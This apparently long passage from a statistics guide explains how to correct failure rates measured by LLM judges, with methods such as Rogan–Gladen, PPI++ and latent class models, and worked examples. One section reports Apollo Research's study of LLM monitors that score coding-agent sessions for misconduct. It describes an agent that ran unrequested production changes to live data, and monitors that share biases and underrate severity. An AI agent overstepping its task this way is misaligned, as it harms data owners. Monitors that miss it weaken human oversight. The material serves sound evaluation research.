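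Lee and colleagues tested this interval in simulations with 1,000 judged cases and 200 reference labels. It contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every rate they tried, while the usual interval around the uncorrected rate almost always missed it, except near the point where the judge's errors cancel. The original 2014 paper misprints the term (1 − θ)² as (1 + θ)², as Fay documents in *prevSeSp*. At a failure rate of 50%, copying the misprint into code would multiply the contribution of specificity by nine.

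### Estimates below zero

If the judge in the example had flagged 2% of conversations instead of 5%, the corrected rate would be −1.3%. The corrected rate is negative whenever the apparent rate is lower than the estimated false positive rate. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for veterinary surveys, warns that such results are inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity.

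One explanation is chance, since an estimate of specificity from 150 non-failures could easily be a point or two too low. Another is that the non-failures in the substudy were harder to judge than ordinary ones, perhaps because the developer collected borderline cases. More labels of the same kind would fix the first problem but not the second.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether items that language models recommended were in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, it estimated the judge's specificity from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. For a catalogue of Amazon products, the corrected rates ranged from 44.4% to 65.4%, and the correction did not change the order of the results.

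Researchers often replace a negative estimate with zero. This is reasonable for a single rate, but it biases an average over many models upwards, because it raises the estimates that fall below zero and leaves those that are too high unchanged.

A judge that flags nothing poses a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated judges for agents that carry out transactions, reports this result on one dataset and concludes that, without human labels, a measured rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate. That conclusion is too strong if the judge's sensitivity is known. If a judge reliably catches a fifth of failures, zero flags in 1,000 conversations would put the true rate below about 1.5%. But a judge that never recognises the failures in a particular dataset would flag nothing even if 30% of the conversations were failures, and only reference labels from that dataset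 could reveal this.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the apparent failure rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It takes the share of unlabelled cases that the judge marks as failures and adds the judge's average error on a labelled sample, counting a missed failure as +1 and a false alarm as −1.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 conversations and obtains reference labels for a random sample of 500. In the sample, the judge misses 3 of the 14 failures and raises 17 false alarms, so the average error is (3 − 17)/500, or −2.8 points. If the judge flags 5% of the other 9,500 conversations, the PPI estimate is 5% − 2.8% = 2.2%.

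A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge's labels count. It starts from the failure rate in the labelled sample and corrects it for any difference between that sample and the rest:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{unlabelled}} - p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here Ȳ is the share of labelled cases that are failures, the two values of p are the shares that the judge flags, and λ is a weight. In the example, the judge flags 28 of the labelled conversations (5.6%) and 5% of the others. The labelled sample therefore seems to contain slightly too many flagged conversations, and probably too many failures.

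The weight determines how far to lower the estimate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the value that minimises the variance:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{n}{n+m}\,(a - b)$$

where n and m are the numbers of unlabelled and labelled cases, a is the judge's precision, and b is the share of unflagged cases that are failures. In the example, a is 11/28 (39.3%) and b is 3/472 (0.6%), so the weight is 0.95 × 0.387, or 0.37. The estimate is 2.8% − 0.37 × 0.6%, or about 2.6%.

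The developer would get the same answer by estimating failures separately for flagged and unflagged conversations, then adding them. The judge flags 503 of the 10,000 conversations, and 39.3% of those, or 198, are failures. Of the 9,497 it leaves unflagged, 0.6%, or about 60, are failures. The total is 258 failures, or 2.6%.

Plain PPI is the same formula with a weight of 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that the Rogan–Gladen estimate is the same formula too, with a weight of 1/J. The methods can therefore be compared on the same 500 labels:

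| Method | Weight | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels only | 0 | 2.8% | ±1.4 points |
| PPI++ | 0.37 | 2.6% | ±1.2 points |
| PPI | 1 | 2.2% | ±1.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.33 | 2.0% | ±2.3 points |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate attributes the extra flags in the labelled sample to extra failures, and scales them up to allow for failures the judge misses. But about 60% of this judge's flags are false alarms, so many of the extra flags are probably false alarms too, which PPI++ takes into account.

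Rogan–Gladen and plain PPI both do worse here than ignoring the judge and counting the failures among the 500 reference labels. PPI++ does slightly better than that count. With PPI++, the judge's verdicts on 9,500 conversations improve the estimate about as much as 190 additional reference labels would.

### Variance and shifted samples

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, plain PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. PPI++ with the best weight has lower variance still, and no comparable method can improve on it without further information about the cases. The gap widens as the judge gets worse. In simulations with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

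They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two anonymous replies. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using two language models as judges and treating 10% of the human votes as the labelled sample.

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval, in points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 |
| PPI | 35–44 |
| PPI++ | 27–30 |

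A Rogan–Gladen interval that covers at least three quarters of the possible range is useless, but PPI++ does not seem to have helped much either. The labelled samples contained only about 41 to 49 votes, and simply counting those votes would give a 90% interval about 23 to 26 percentage points wide.

Lee and colleagues got much narrower Rogan–Gladen intervals on other Chatbot Arena data, averaging 18 to 27 points wide even at the stricter 95% level. Their models were probably easier for a judge to tell apart, since the true win rates ranged from 21% to 85%. In Chen and colleagues' comparisons, by contrast, Claude won between 45% and 52% of the votes, and J was between 0.14 and 0.46.

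Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator can have a higher variance than the alternatives. They also work out when it beats counting the reference labels alone, assuming an unlimited supply of judged cases. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% at a failure rate of 50%, the most favourable case, and about 98% at a failure rate of 2%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

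One argument for the Rogan–Gladen estimate is that it can work when the labelled sample differs from the cases a developer wants to measure. PPI and PPI++ require a labelled sample that is representative of the main one, such as a random subset of it. Rogan–Gladen requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity be the same in both samples.

In the first example, the substudy had 50 failures and 150 non-failures, a failure rate of 25%, while the main sample's estimated rate was 2.6%. The judge flagged about 22% of the substudy, 2.75 points below the true rate, so plain PPI would add 2.75 points to the apparent rate of 5% and give nearly 8%. PPI++ would give about 11%, because it would apply the substudy's precision of 90% to a main sample where precision is much lower. The difference in failure rates does not affect Rogan–Gladen, which uses only the judge's error rates among failures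 and among non-failures.

Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that kept the true rate at 50% in the main sample and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled sample. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. Chen and colleagues assume throughout that the labelled cases are a random draw, and leave other situations to future work. The two papers don't contradict each other, because Chen and colleagues compare variance when the labelled sample is representative, while Lee and colleagues compare bias when it isn't.

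However, a sample with a different failure rate often also has a different mix of failures, which can change the judge's sensitivity, as with the AI Security Leaderboard's biology and cyberattack jailbreaks. As a partial remedy, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's failure rate, and combining the results.

A developer who can label a random sample of the cases being measured should prefer PPI++. If the developer deliberately labels some kinds of case more often, the labels need weighting first. Rogan–Gladen is more useful when the labels come from a set of cases with a different failure rate and there is good evidence that the judge's error rates carry over to the cases being measured.

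### When the uncorrected rate is closer

Correction replaces a steady bias with random error, and the random error can be larger. Greiner (2003), in *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator*, compared the corrected and uncorrected estimates using mean squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the variance. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Greiner used an approximation and simulations to show that the corrected estimate can have the higher mean squared error.

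In the first example, if the true rate is 2.6%, the apparent rate of 5% is 2.4 points too high. The standard error of the corrected rate is 1.8 points, so correcting is worthwhile. With fewer than about 80 non-failures in the substudy, the standard error would exceed 2.4 points, and the uncorrected rate would typically be closer to the truth. Correction also adds only noise when the judge's two kinds of error cancel, which for this judge happens at a true failure rate of 13%.

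Even with a lower total error, the uncorrected rate isn't trustworthy, because its usual 95% interval, 4.6% to 5.4%, would still exclude the true rate. A developer with very few reference labels can publish the uncorrected rate as a description of what the judge flagged, along with the much wider corrected interval.

Correction can also make a correct ranking wrong. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by win rate on Chatbot Arena, using different judges and 100 random splits of the data. They checked how often the full order matched the order from human votes.

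| Judge | Share of pairs labelled | Uncorrected order right | Corrected order right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the uncorrected ranking was usually right, and correcting it with a small labelled sample added noise that made it worse. With a larger labelled sample, the corrected ranking did better than the uncorrected one, partly because fewer pairs were left for computing the uncorrected ranking. In practice, a developer doesn't know whether the uncorrected ranking is right.

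### Two models, one set of error rates

To save on reference labels, a developer might estimate a judge's error rates on one model and use them to correct the rates of several. For two models, the corrected difference is then

$$\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_B = \frac{p_A - p_B}{J}$$

Dividing the observed difference by J undoes the shrinkage if the judge's error rates are the same for both models. If they aren't, the correction makes the error in the difference larger. It also can't change which model looks worse, because J is positive for any useful judge. A difference that starts with the wrong sign therefore keeps that sign and gets larger.

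*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* works out the size of the error. If the developer corrects model A's rate with model B's error rates, the bias is

$$\frac{\theta_A\,(Se_A - Se_B) - (1-\theta_A)(Sp_A - Sp_B)}{J_B}$$

Suppose models A and B both fail 2% of the time and the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 for both, but its false positive rate is 4% for A and 3% for B. Correcting both models with B's error rates puts A's failure rate at 3.3%, 1.3 points too high. If the judge's J (sensitivity minus false positive rate) for B were 0.3 instead of 0.77, the same one-point difference in false positive rates would make A's corrected rate 3.3 points too high.

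The paper demonstrates this on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions that tests capability, not safety. The positive label means that the model answered correctly. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and two larger models judged whether their reasoning led to the right answer, without seeing the answer itself. The "shared" column uses Qwen's error rates for both models. Gaps are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

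| Subject and judge | J for Gemma 3 | J for Qwen 2.5 | True gap | Uncorrected gap | Shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen, but both judges scored it lower. Dividing this uncorrected gap by Qwen's J nearly doubled it for one judge and more than doubled it for the other. The 95% intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have confidently concluded that Qwen was more accurate. Much of the error came from how the judges labelled correct answers. For example, Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's.

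Estimating separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but did not give a useful result. With Mistral Large as the judge, the Rogan–Gladen interval for the biology gap ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ with separate labels got the sign right, but its estimate of +14.9 was about three times the true gap, which fell outside its interval of 5.9 to 23.7. Because the judge is so weak, PPI++ relies mainly on the labelled third of the questions, where Gemma's lead was probably larger by chance.

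The paper recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. These figures are a clear warning in biology but not in maths, where the intervals for the difference in J include zero under both judges. The shared correction still produced a confident lead for Qwen in maths, although the two models were practically tied.

The sizes of these errors depend on the models, judges and questions, and we can infer little from them about how a current judge performs on safety tests. But the formula for the bias also applies to failure labels.

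### The correction in a study of AI peer reviewers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, used the Rogan–Gladen estimate to measure how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. Their label records a match instead of a failure, but the correction works the same way. They had 65,704 pairs of criticisms from reviews of 82 papers, too many to compare by hand, so GPT-5.4 judged whether each pair matched.

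To measure the judge's errors, the researchers assembled 164 pairs with reference labels. The judge correctly labelled 61 of the 70 matching pairs, a sensitivity of 87.1%, and 91 of the 94 non-matching pairs, a specificity of 96.8%. J is therefore about 0.84, and the correction subtracts 3.2 percentage points from each apparent rate and divides the result by 0.84.

| Pairs of reviewers | Apparent match rate | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
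|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0–7.7% |
| A human and an AI | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3–9.0% |
| Two different AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2–25.4% |

The correction hardly changes the rate for AI models, because missed matches and false matches nearly cancel out. It almost halves the rate for humans, where matches are rare.

Pairs from the same paper are not independent, since a paper with one glaring flaw will produce many matches. The researchers therefore used a cluster bootstrap. They drew 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the apparent rate from all the pairs in those papers. They also drew new values of sensitivity and specificity from the range consistent with 70 and 94 labelled pairs, and applied the correction. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval, which therefore reflects both uncertainty about the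 judge and differences between papers. They set any negative estimate to zero.

Kim and colleagues report that AI reviewers overlap roughly six times as often as human reviewers do. The uncorrected ratio is only 3.5, and much of the reported contrast depends on correcting for the judge's three false matches among 94 pairs. With two false matches the corrected ratio would be about five, and with four about nine. The finding that AI reviewers overlap more is much more secure than the factor of six, because the two intervals in the table are far apart.

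The 164 pairs may also be unsuitable for correcting the human rate. None compares two human reviewers, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether the error rates apply to human pairs. Of the 94 non-matching pairs, 27 (29%) were different criticisms of the same part of a paper, which are presumably the easiest to mistake for a match. Only about 9% of non-matching pairs from two humans were of this kind. If all three false matches were of this kind, the false positive rate for humans would be about 1% instead of 3.2%. The corrected human rate would then be 5.8%, and AI reviewers would overlap between three and four times as often as humans.

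### What a report should disclose

These recalculations are possible because Kim and colleagues published the raw rates and the four counts behind the judge's error rates. Most of what a reader needs to redo a correction fits in a few lines:

| Disclosure | What it allows a reader to do |
|---|---|
| Number of cases judged and number flagged | Calculate the apparent rate and its sampling error |
| Correct flags, false alarms, missed failures and correct non-flags in the substudy | Calculate sensitivity, specificity, J and precision, with intervals |
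| How cases entered the substudy, with the sampling rate for each group | Apply weights and choose between Rogan–Gladen and PPI++ |
| The same counts for each model and type of failure | Check whether the models can share error rates |
| Which cases share a user, prompt or document | Allow for clustering |
| Method of correction and treatment of negative estimates | Reproduce the published figure |

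Counts are better than percentages because rounding can hide differences that affect the corrected rate. In a substudy of 150 non-failures, a reported specificity of 97% could mean either four or five false alarms. The corrected rate in the first example would be 3.0% with four and 2.2% with five.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* adds that a report should state which sources of uncertainty its intervals cover, such as the choice of test cases, the choice of labelled cases, or differences between repeated runs of the judge. When two models respond to the same prompts, the report should also keep their responses paired. A prompt that makes both models fail provides little information about the difference between them, and an analysis that treats the responses as independent will usually overstate the uncertainty in that difference.

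Along with the counts, a report should describe how people produced the reference labels, including how they defined a failure and which version of the judge they were checking. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* discloses that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which biases labellers towards agreeing with the judge. No formula can correct for this bias without a second set of labels, but a reader who knows about it can treat the judge's reported error rates as probably too low.

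## Estimating failure rates when the correct label is in doubt

The corrections so far assume the reference label is correct, but careful experts sometimes disagree about what it should be. When psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies from ChatGPT and earlier models to people in serious distress, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time, according to OpenAI. How much this disagreement affects an estimated failure rate depends on why they disagreed.

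### Why careful reviewers disagree

Some disagreements are slips. A tired reviewer overlooks the last line of a reply and would change the label on a second reading.

Reviewers sometimes disagree about a label because they lack information. If a user asks how many painkillers are dangerous, one reviewer may picture a worried parent and another a person considering suicide, and the conversation may not show which reviewer is right.

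Careful reviewers with the same facts can also disagree because the definition of a failure permits both answers. A rule against encouraging emotional dependence does not settle whether a chatbot may tell a lonely user that it is always available. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls this problem "vagueness" and uses "ambiguity" for cases with too little context.

A second reading fixes a slip, and more context can settle an ambiguous case. A vague definition needs a decision about policy.

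The clinicians' agreement rate isn't enough to tell which of these problems they had. If all their disagreements came from independent slips, each clinician would have mislabelled about 13–18% of the replies. But if nobody slipped and opinion was evenly split on every disputed reply, about half (46–58%) would have no single correct label.

The same clinicians found 39–52% fewer undesired replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. If they accidentally mislabeled replies equally often for both models, the improvement would probably look smaller than it was. But if they were applying different definitions, the size of the improvement would depend on whose definition OpenAI used.

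Rating forms can hide this kind of disagreement. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that a rater who considers both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable usually has to pick one. They recommend letting raters select every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option.

Their reanalysis of ratings of online comments illustrates the difference. The raters could choose an answer that combined "not toxic" and "hard to say", and nobody knows how many of the raters who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best of five judges and matched the human decision on 61% of comments, while Mistral Small matched it on 6%. If 40% would have, Mistral Small matched every decision and Sonnet matched only 42%. The models are old and the 40% assumption is extreme, but the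 example shows that the choice of judge can depend on opinions that the rating form did not record.

### Raters from different backgrounds

Safety judgments also differ between groups of people. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, examined eight datasets of ratings for safety, offensiveness and similar qualities. They grouped raters' countries into cultural zones, based partly on the World Values Survey. In six datasets, a rater's zone helped to predict the ratings even after controlling for demographics such as age and gender. The effect was modest, explaining on average about 5% of the variation between raters.

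One study divided raters into four groups by cultural values and looked for items that probably only one group would consider unsafe. In most datasets, about 10% of items qualified. One was an angry comment about the Catholic Church. All five raters from more traditional countries considered it offensive, while none of the eight from more secular countries did. With a stricter threshold, the share of qualifying items fell to about 3%.

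Some of the 10% is probably due to chance. The method accepts groups with as few as three raters. If 30% of people in each of two groups consider an item unsafe, and three people from each group rate it, the item will qualify about 17% of the time even though the groups don't differ. Most items had many more raters, which makes this less likely.

*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found similar differences in a simulation with AI-generated images. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged 24 to 28 examples of bias that panels drawn from the other raters marked safe.

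Language models are not yet a proven substitute for varied raters. Saakyan and colleagues tested four small models. On the one dataset with ratings from all four cultural groups, none consistently beat a rule that labels everything unsafe. The models were more useful for finding items on which the groups might disagree, so that people could review those first.

### One label or a distribution

When labelers disagree, an expert or panel can adjudicate by settling on a single label. The alternative is to report how the labels were distributed.

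Adjudication makes most sense when a law or written policy defines the failure. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish measurement error, which makes a label depart from the chosen definition, from disputes about whether the definition is a good one. An expert can correct measurement error without settling those disputes. Adjudication also removes annotators' slips, which would look like differences of opinion in a distribution of labels, and it gives developers the yes-or-no answer they eventually need when deciding whether to block a reply.

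The case for a distribution is that another qualified expert might have ruled differently. Suppose all clinicians reject 40 of 1,000 replies, some reject another 60, and nobody objects to the rest. The failure rate depends on how the developer combines their labels:

| Rule | If 40% reject each disputed reply | If 60% reject each disputed reply |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of a large panel | 4.0% | 10.0% |
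| Average share of clinicians who object | 6.4% | 7.6% |
| Any objection counts | 10.0% | 10.0% |

With a majority vote, a modest change in the panel's membership more than doubles the failure rate for the same replies. The average share changes less, but it treats a reply that slightly offends everyone the same as one that a minority considers dangerous. Counting any objection protects minorities, and Saakyan and colleagues rely on this rule when they describe their 10% as false negatives. But it also counts a reply as a failure when a single rater objects by mistake, so the rate rises as the panel grows.

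A developer can combine the two approaches by correcting slips and supplying missing context, then applying the written policy where it gives an answer. In the example, the developer could report that 4% of replies were undisputed failures and another 6% were disputed, which is more informative than any single rate in the table.

The developer should also keep each reviewer's original label. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software for detecting strokes in brain scans, kept only the radiologists' consensus. The researchers therefore couldn't calculate how often the radiologists had agreed, and they had to assume a range of error rates for the consensus.

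### Judges measured against an imperfect reference

Errors in the reference labels can make a judge look worse or better than it is. Suppose 200 of 10,000 conversations are failures. Reviewers catch 190 of them but wrongly label 98 harmless conversations as failures, so their labels contain 288 failures. A perfect judge would flag only the 200 real ones, including 190 of the reviewers' 288. Its measured sensitivity would be 66%, and a developer might reject it because it appeared to miss a third of failures.

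In general, let π be the share of the reviewers' failures that are real, and ω the share of their non-failures that are actually failures. If the judge and the reviewers make independent mistakes, then

$$J_{\text{measured}} = (\pi - \omega)\,J$$

Here π is 190/288 and ω is 10/9,712, so the measured J is about 0.66 times the true J. The example judge, whose true J is 0.75, would appear to have a J of 0.49. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows how to undo this kind of distortion, but the correction also requires errors to be independent.

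Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. Suppose neither the reviewers nor the judge raises false alarms, but 80 of the 200 failures are too subtle for either to catch. The reviewers record the other 120, and the judge flags 114 of those. The judge's measured sensitivity is 95%, but it has caught only 57% of the real failures. Correcting the judge's apparent failure rate of 1.14% with the measured sensitivity gives 1.2%, which is the failure rate the reviewers recorded, not the true rate of 2%. More labels from the same reviewers would not reveal the problem.

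### Apollo Research's model-made labels

Shared mistakes are a particular concern when language models produce the reference labels. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested 16 models as monitors, which read records of AI agents writing software and score any misconduct from 1 to 10. Apollo created 2,904 test cases by using a language model to insert failures, such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions, into real coding sessions.

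Apollo Research knew which failure it had inserted into each session, but the severity was a matter of judgement. To produce the reference labels, it used several models to score and review each case in several stages, and told the models which failure it had inserted. The monitors had only the session and a scoring guide, so missing information was less likely to cause mistakes in the reference labels than in the monitors' scores.

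Apollo Research adjusted this process until the scores matched its team's intuitions in 99 of 100 cases reviewed by hand. One mismatch in 100 is consistent with a true mismatch rate of up to about 5%. The true rate could be higher if the team adjusted the process using the same cases, or saw the models' scores before forming its own opinion.

The organisation calls circularity its most important caveat. A monitor scores well if it agrees with the models that made the reference labels, even if those models are wrong. This may have affected the results, since Claude Opus 4.8 had the best correlation with the reference (0.90) but correlated even more closely with Claude Sonnet 5 (0.93).

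One possible explanation is that both Claude models are more accurate than the reference used as ground truth. If all three made independent errors, the correlation between any two would roughly equal the product of their correlations with the true severity. If we take Sonnet's correlation with the reference as 0.89, the correlations with true severity would be about 0.97 for Opus, 0.96 for Sonnet and 0.93 for the reference.

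The other explanation is that the Claude models share biases. Apollo Research calculated how far each monitor's scores were from the reference and correlated these differences between monitors. The correlations reached 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Errors in the reference would raise these correlations for every pair of monitors, but Gemini models showed no comparable family pattern. Shared biases are therefore probably at least part of the explanation.

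Apollo Research also found that averaging scores from different companies' models beat any single model. This is plausible, because different biases can partly cancel out. But the reference was also a combination of models, so an average may score well partly because it resembles the reference. Independent human scores for a random sample of sessions would help separate the two effects.

In one session, an agent was supposed to fix a bug and write tests, but it also ran a full production process that made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. The reference severity was 8. GPT-5.5 gave the session a 7, Opus 4.8 gave it a 5, and the older Sonnet 4.6 gave it a 2 because the fix was correct and nothing had gone wrong. The models mostly agreed about what the agent had done but disagreed about whether severity means the risk it took or the damage that followed. If a developer counted scores of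 7 or more as failures, its choice of monitor would determine which definition it used, without anyone having discussed it.

A follow-up, Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026), used similar reference labels to test which instructions help monitors. Removing the scoring guide increased the average error by 0.084 points. Apollo Research acknowledges that this is unsurprising, because the reference scores were based partly on the same guide.

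### Estimating error rates without a reference

If no reference label is good enough, an analyst can try to infer error rates from how several judges agree and disagree. Latent class models do this by treating the true label as a hidden category.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes an influential method for combining labels from many raters. The calculation can start by provisionally treating the majority vote as correct and estimating each rater's sensitivity and specificity against it. It then uses those estimates to recalculate the probability that each case is a failure, giving more weight to more accurate raters. These two steps repeat until the estimates settle.

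The most probable label can differ from the majority vote. Suppose 10% of cases are failures. One rater has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99, while two others each have a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90. If only the first rater flags a case, the majority label is "no failure", but the probability of a failure is about 68%.

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) applies a model of this kind to both human and automated judges. It starts by assuming that humans are usually right, but still estimates their sensitivity and specificity.

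Two judges labeling a single set of cases are not enough to estimate the failure rate. There are five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the failure rate) but only three independent counts, because the fourth cell of the two-by-two table follows from the total. Hui and Walter (1980) solved this by applying the same two tests to two populations with different disease rates. The second population adds three counts but only one unknown, giving six counts for six unknowns.

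Suppose two judges each label 10,000 conversations from service A and 10,000 from service B:

| Labels | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges flag | 765 | 2,910 |
| Only judge 1 flags | 485 | 590 |
| Only judge 2 flags | 1,035 | 1,290 |
| Neither flags | 7,715 | 5,210 |

Judge 1 flags 12.5% of conversations from A and 35% from B. Judge 2 flags 18% and 42%. If their labels were unrelated, both would flag 12.5% × 18%, or 2.25%, of A's conversations. They actually both flag 7.65%, an excess of 5.4 percentage points. The excess for B is 14.4 points. When the judges' errors are independent, real failures are the only reason for this excess, and its size is

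$$\text{excess} = J_1 J_2\,\theta(1-\theta)$$

The apparent rates rise from A to B by 22.5 points for judge 1 and 24 points for judge 2. These increases equal J₁(θ_B − θ_A) and J₂(θ_B − θ_A). Dividing each excess by the product of the two increases eliminates both values of J:

$$\frac{\theta_A(1-\theta_A)}{(\theta_B-\theta_A)^2}=\frac{0.054}{0.225\times0.24}=1 \qquad \frac{\theta_B(1-\theta_B)}{(\theta_B-\theta_A)^2}=\frac{0.144}{0.225\times0.24}\approx2.67$$

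The equations give failure rates of 10% for A and 40% for B. They also have a mirror-image solution, 90% and 60%, but it would make both judges worse than chance. Using the first solution, J₁ = 0.225/0.30 = 0.75 and J₂ = 0.80. Judge 1 therefore has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and judge 2 has 0.90 for both.

The method works only if the two services have different failure rates, each judge has the same error rates on both services, and the judges make independent errors. The six counts are all used to estimate the six unknowns, so they can't also test these assumptions. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the records it reads, so they may differ between agents. Services whose failure rates differ enough for the method to work may also differ in how hard their failures are to recognise.

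### Shared errors among language models

Independence is the harder assumption to defend. It means that one judge's chance of missing a real failure doesn't depend on whether the other misses it, and the same holds for false alarms among non-failures. Language models often learn from similar data, so a reply that misleads one may well mislead another.

Suppose the two judges above label two services with true failure rates of 1% and 5%. Their sensitivities and specificities are unchanged, but both wrongly flag the same 3% of non-failures, instead of the 0.5% expected if their errors were independent. The Hui–Walter method would then estimate failure rates of 5.0% and 8.8%. It would also estimate judge 1's false positive rate at 1.9% instead of the true 5%, because it counts most of the shared false alarms as real failures.

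Evidence from current models suggests that such overlap is common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two replies and compared their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on a general test. Yet they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The information in a group of n judges with an average error correlation of ρ is roughly equivalent to that in

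$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. For these three, that is about 1.4. Using different companies' models did not solve the problem, but adding five weaker open-weight models to six leading ones raised the figure from 1.9 to 3.8.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model in the group. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

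Asking one model repeatedly is worse still. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven small models judge 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts. On the easier questions, ten verdicts from one model carried no more information than one or two independent ones. A standard latent class model treats consistency as accuracy, even when a judge repeats the same mistake ten times. It underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 settings, and its 95% intervals for false acceptances never contained the value calculated from human labels.

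Zhang and Martinez added a parameter for the correlation between repeated verdicts. This raised the intervals' coverage to 90% on the easier questions, though the method generally requires at least five verdicts per case. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) describes related models for three or more different tests. These models replace the independence assumption with assumptions about the form of the dependence.

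Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that something has to come from outside the judges' labels. If errors can be related in any way, and nothing else is known about the judges, their labels are consistent with every failure rate from 0% to 100%. However, even rough limits on the error rates give useful bounds. If sensitivity is at least a and specificity at least b, an apparent rate of p implies

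$$\frac{p+b-1}{b} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{p}{a}$$

with the result cut off at 0% and 100%. For an apparent rate of 5%, a sensitivity of at least 0.80 and a specificity of at least 0.97, the true rate is between 2.1% and 6.3%. The same bounds apply to the combined verdict of several judges, however much their errors overlap, as long as the limits describe the combined verdict.

Estimates that use trusted human labels for a random sample do not require the judges' errors to be independent. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) confirmed this in simulations, where its estimates remained valid even when the errors had a correlation of about 0.82. Latent class models are therefore most useful when such labels are unavailable, or when the human reviewers are too fallible to serve as the reference.

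### Quantitative bias analysis

Without trusted labels, an analyst can still estimate how much the failure rate would change under plausible labeling error rates. Epidemiologists call this quantitative bias analysis. The analyst chooses a range for each error rate, recalculates the failure rate across those ranges and reports the spread. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* explains that analysts cannot get the error rates from the observed data, so they usually take them from validation studies.

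With an apparent failure rate of 5%, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives these estimates:

| | Specificity 0.97 | Specificity 0.98 | Specificity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity 0.70** | 3.0% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| **Sensitivity 0.80** | 2.6% | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| **Sensitivity 0.90** | 2.3% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

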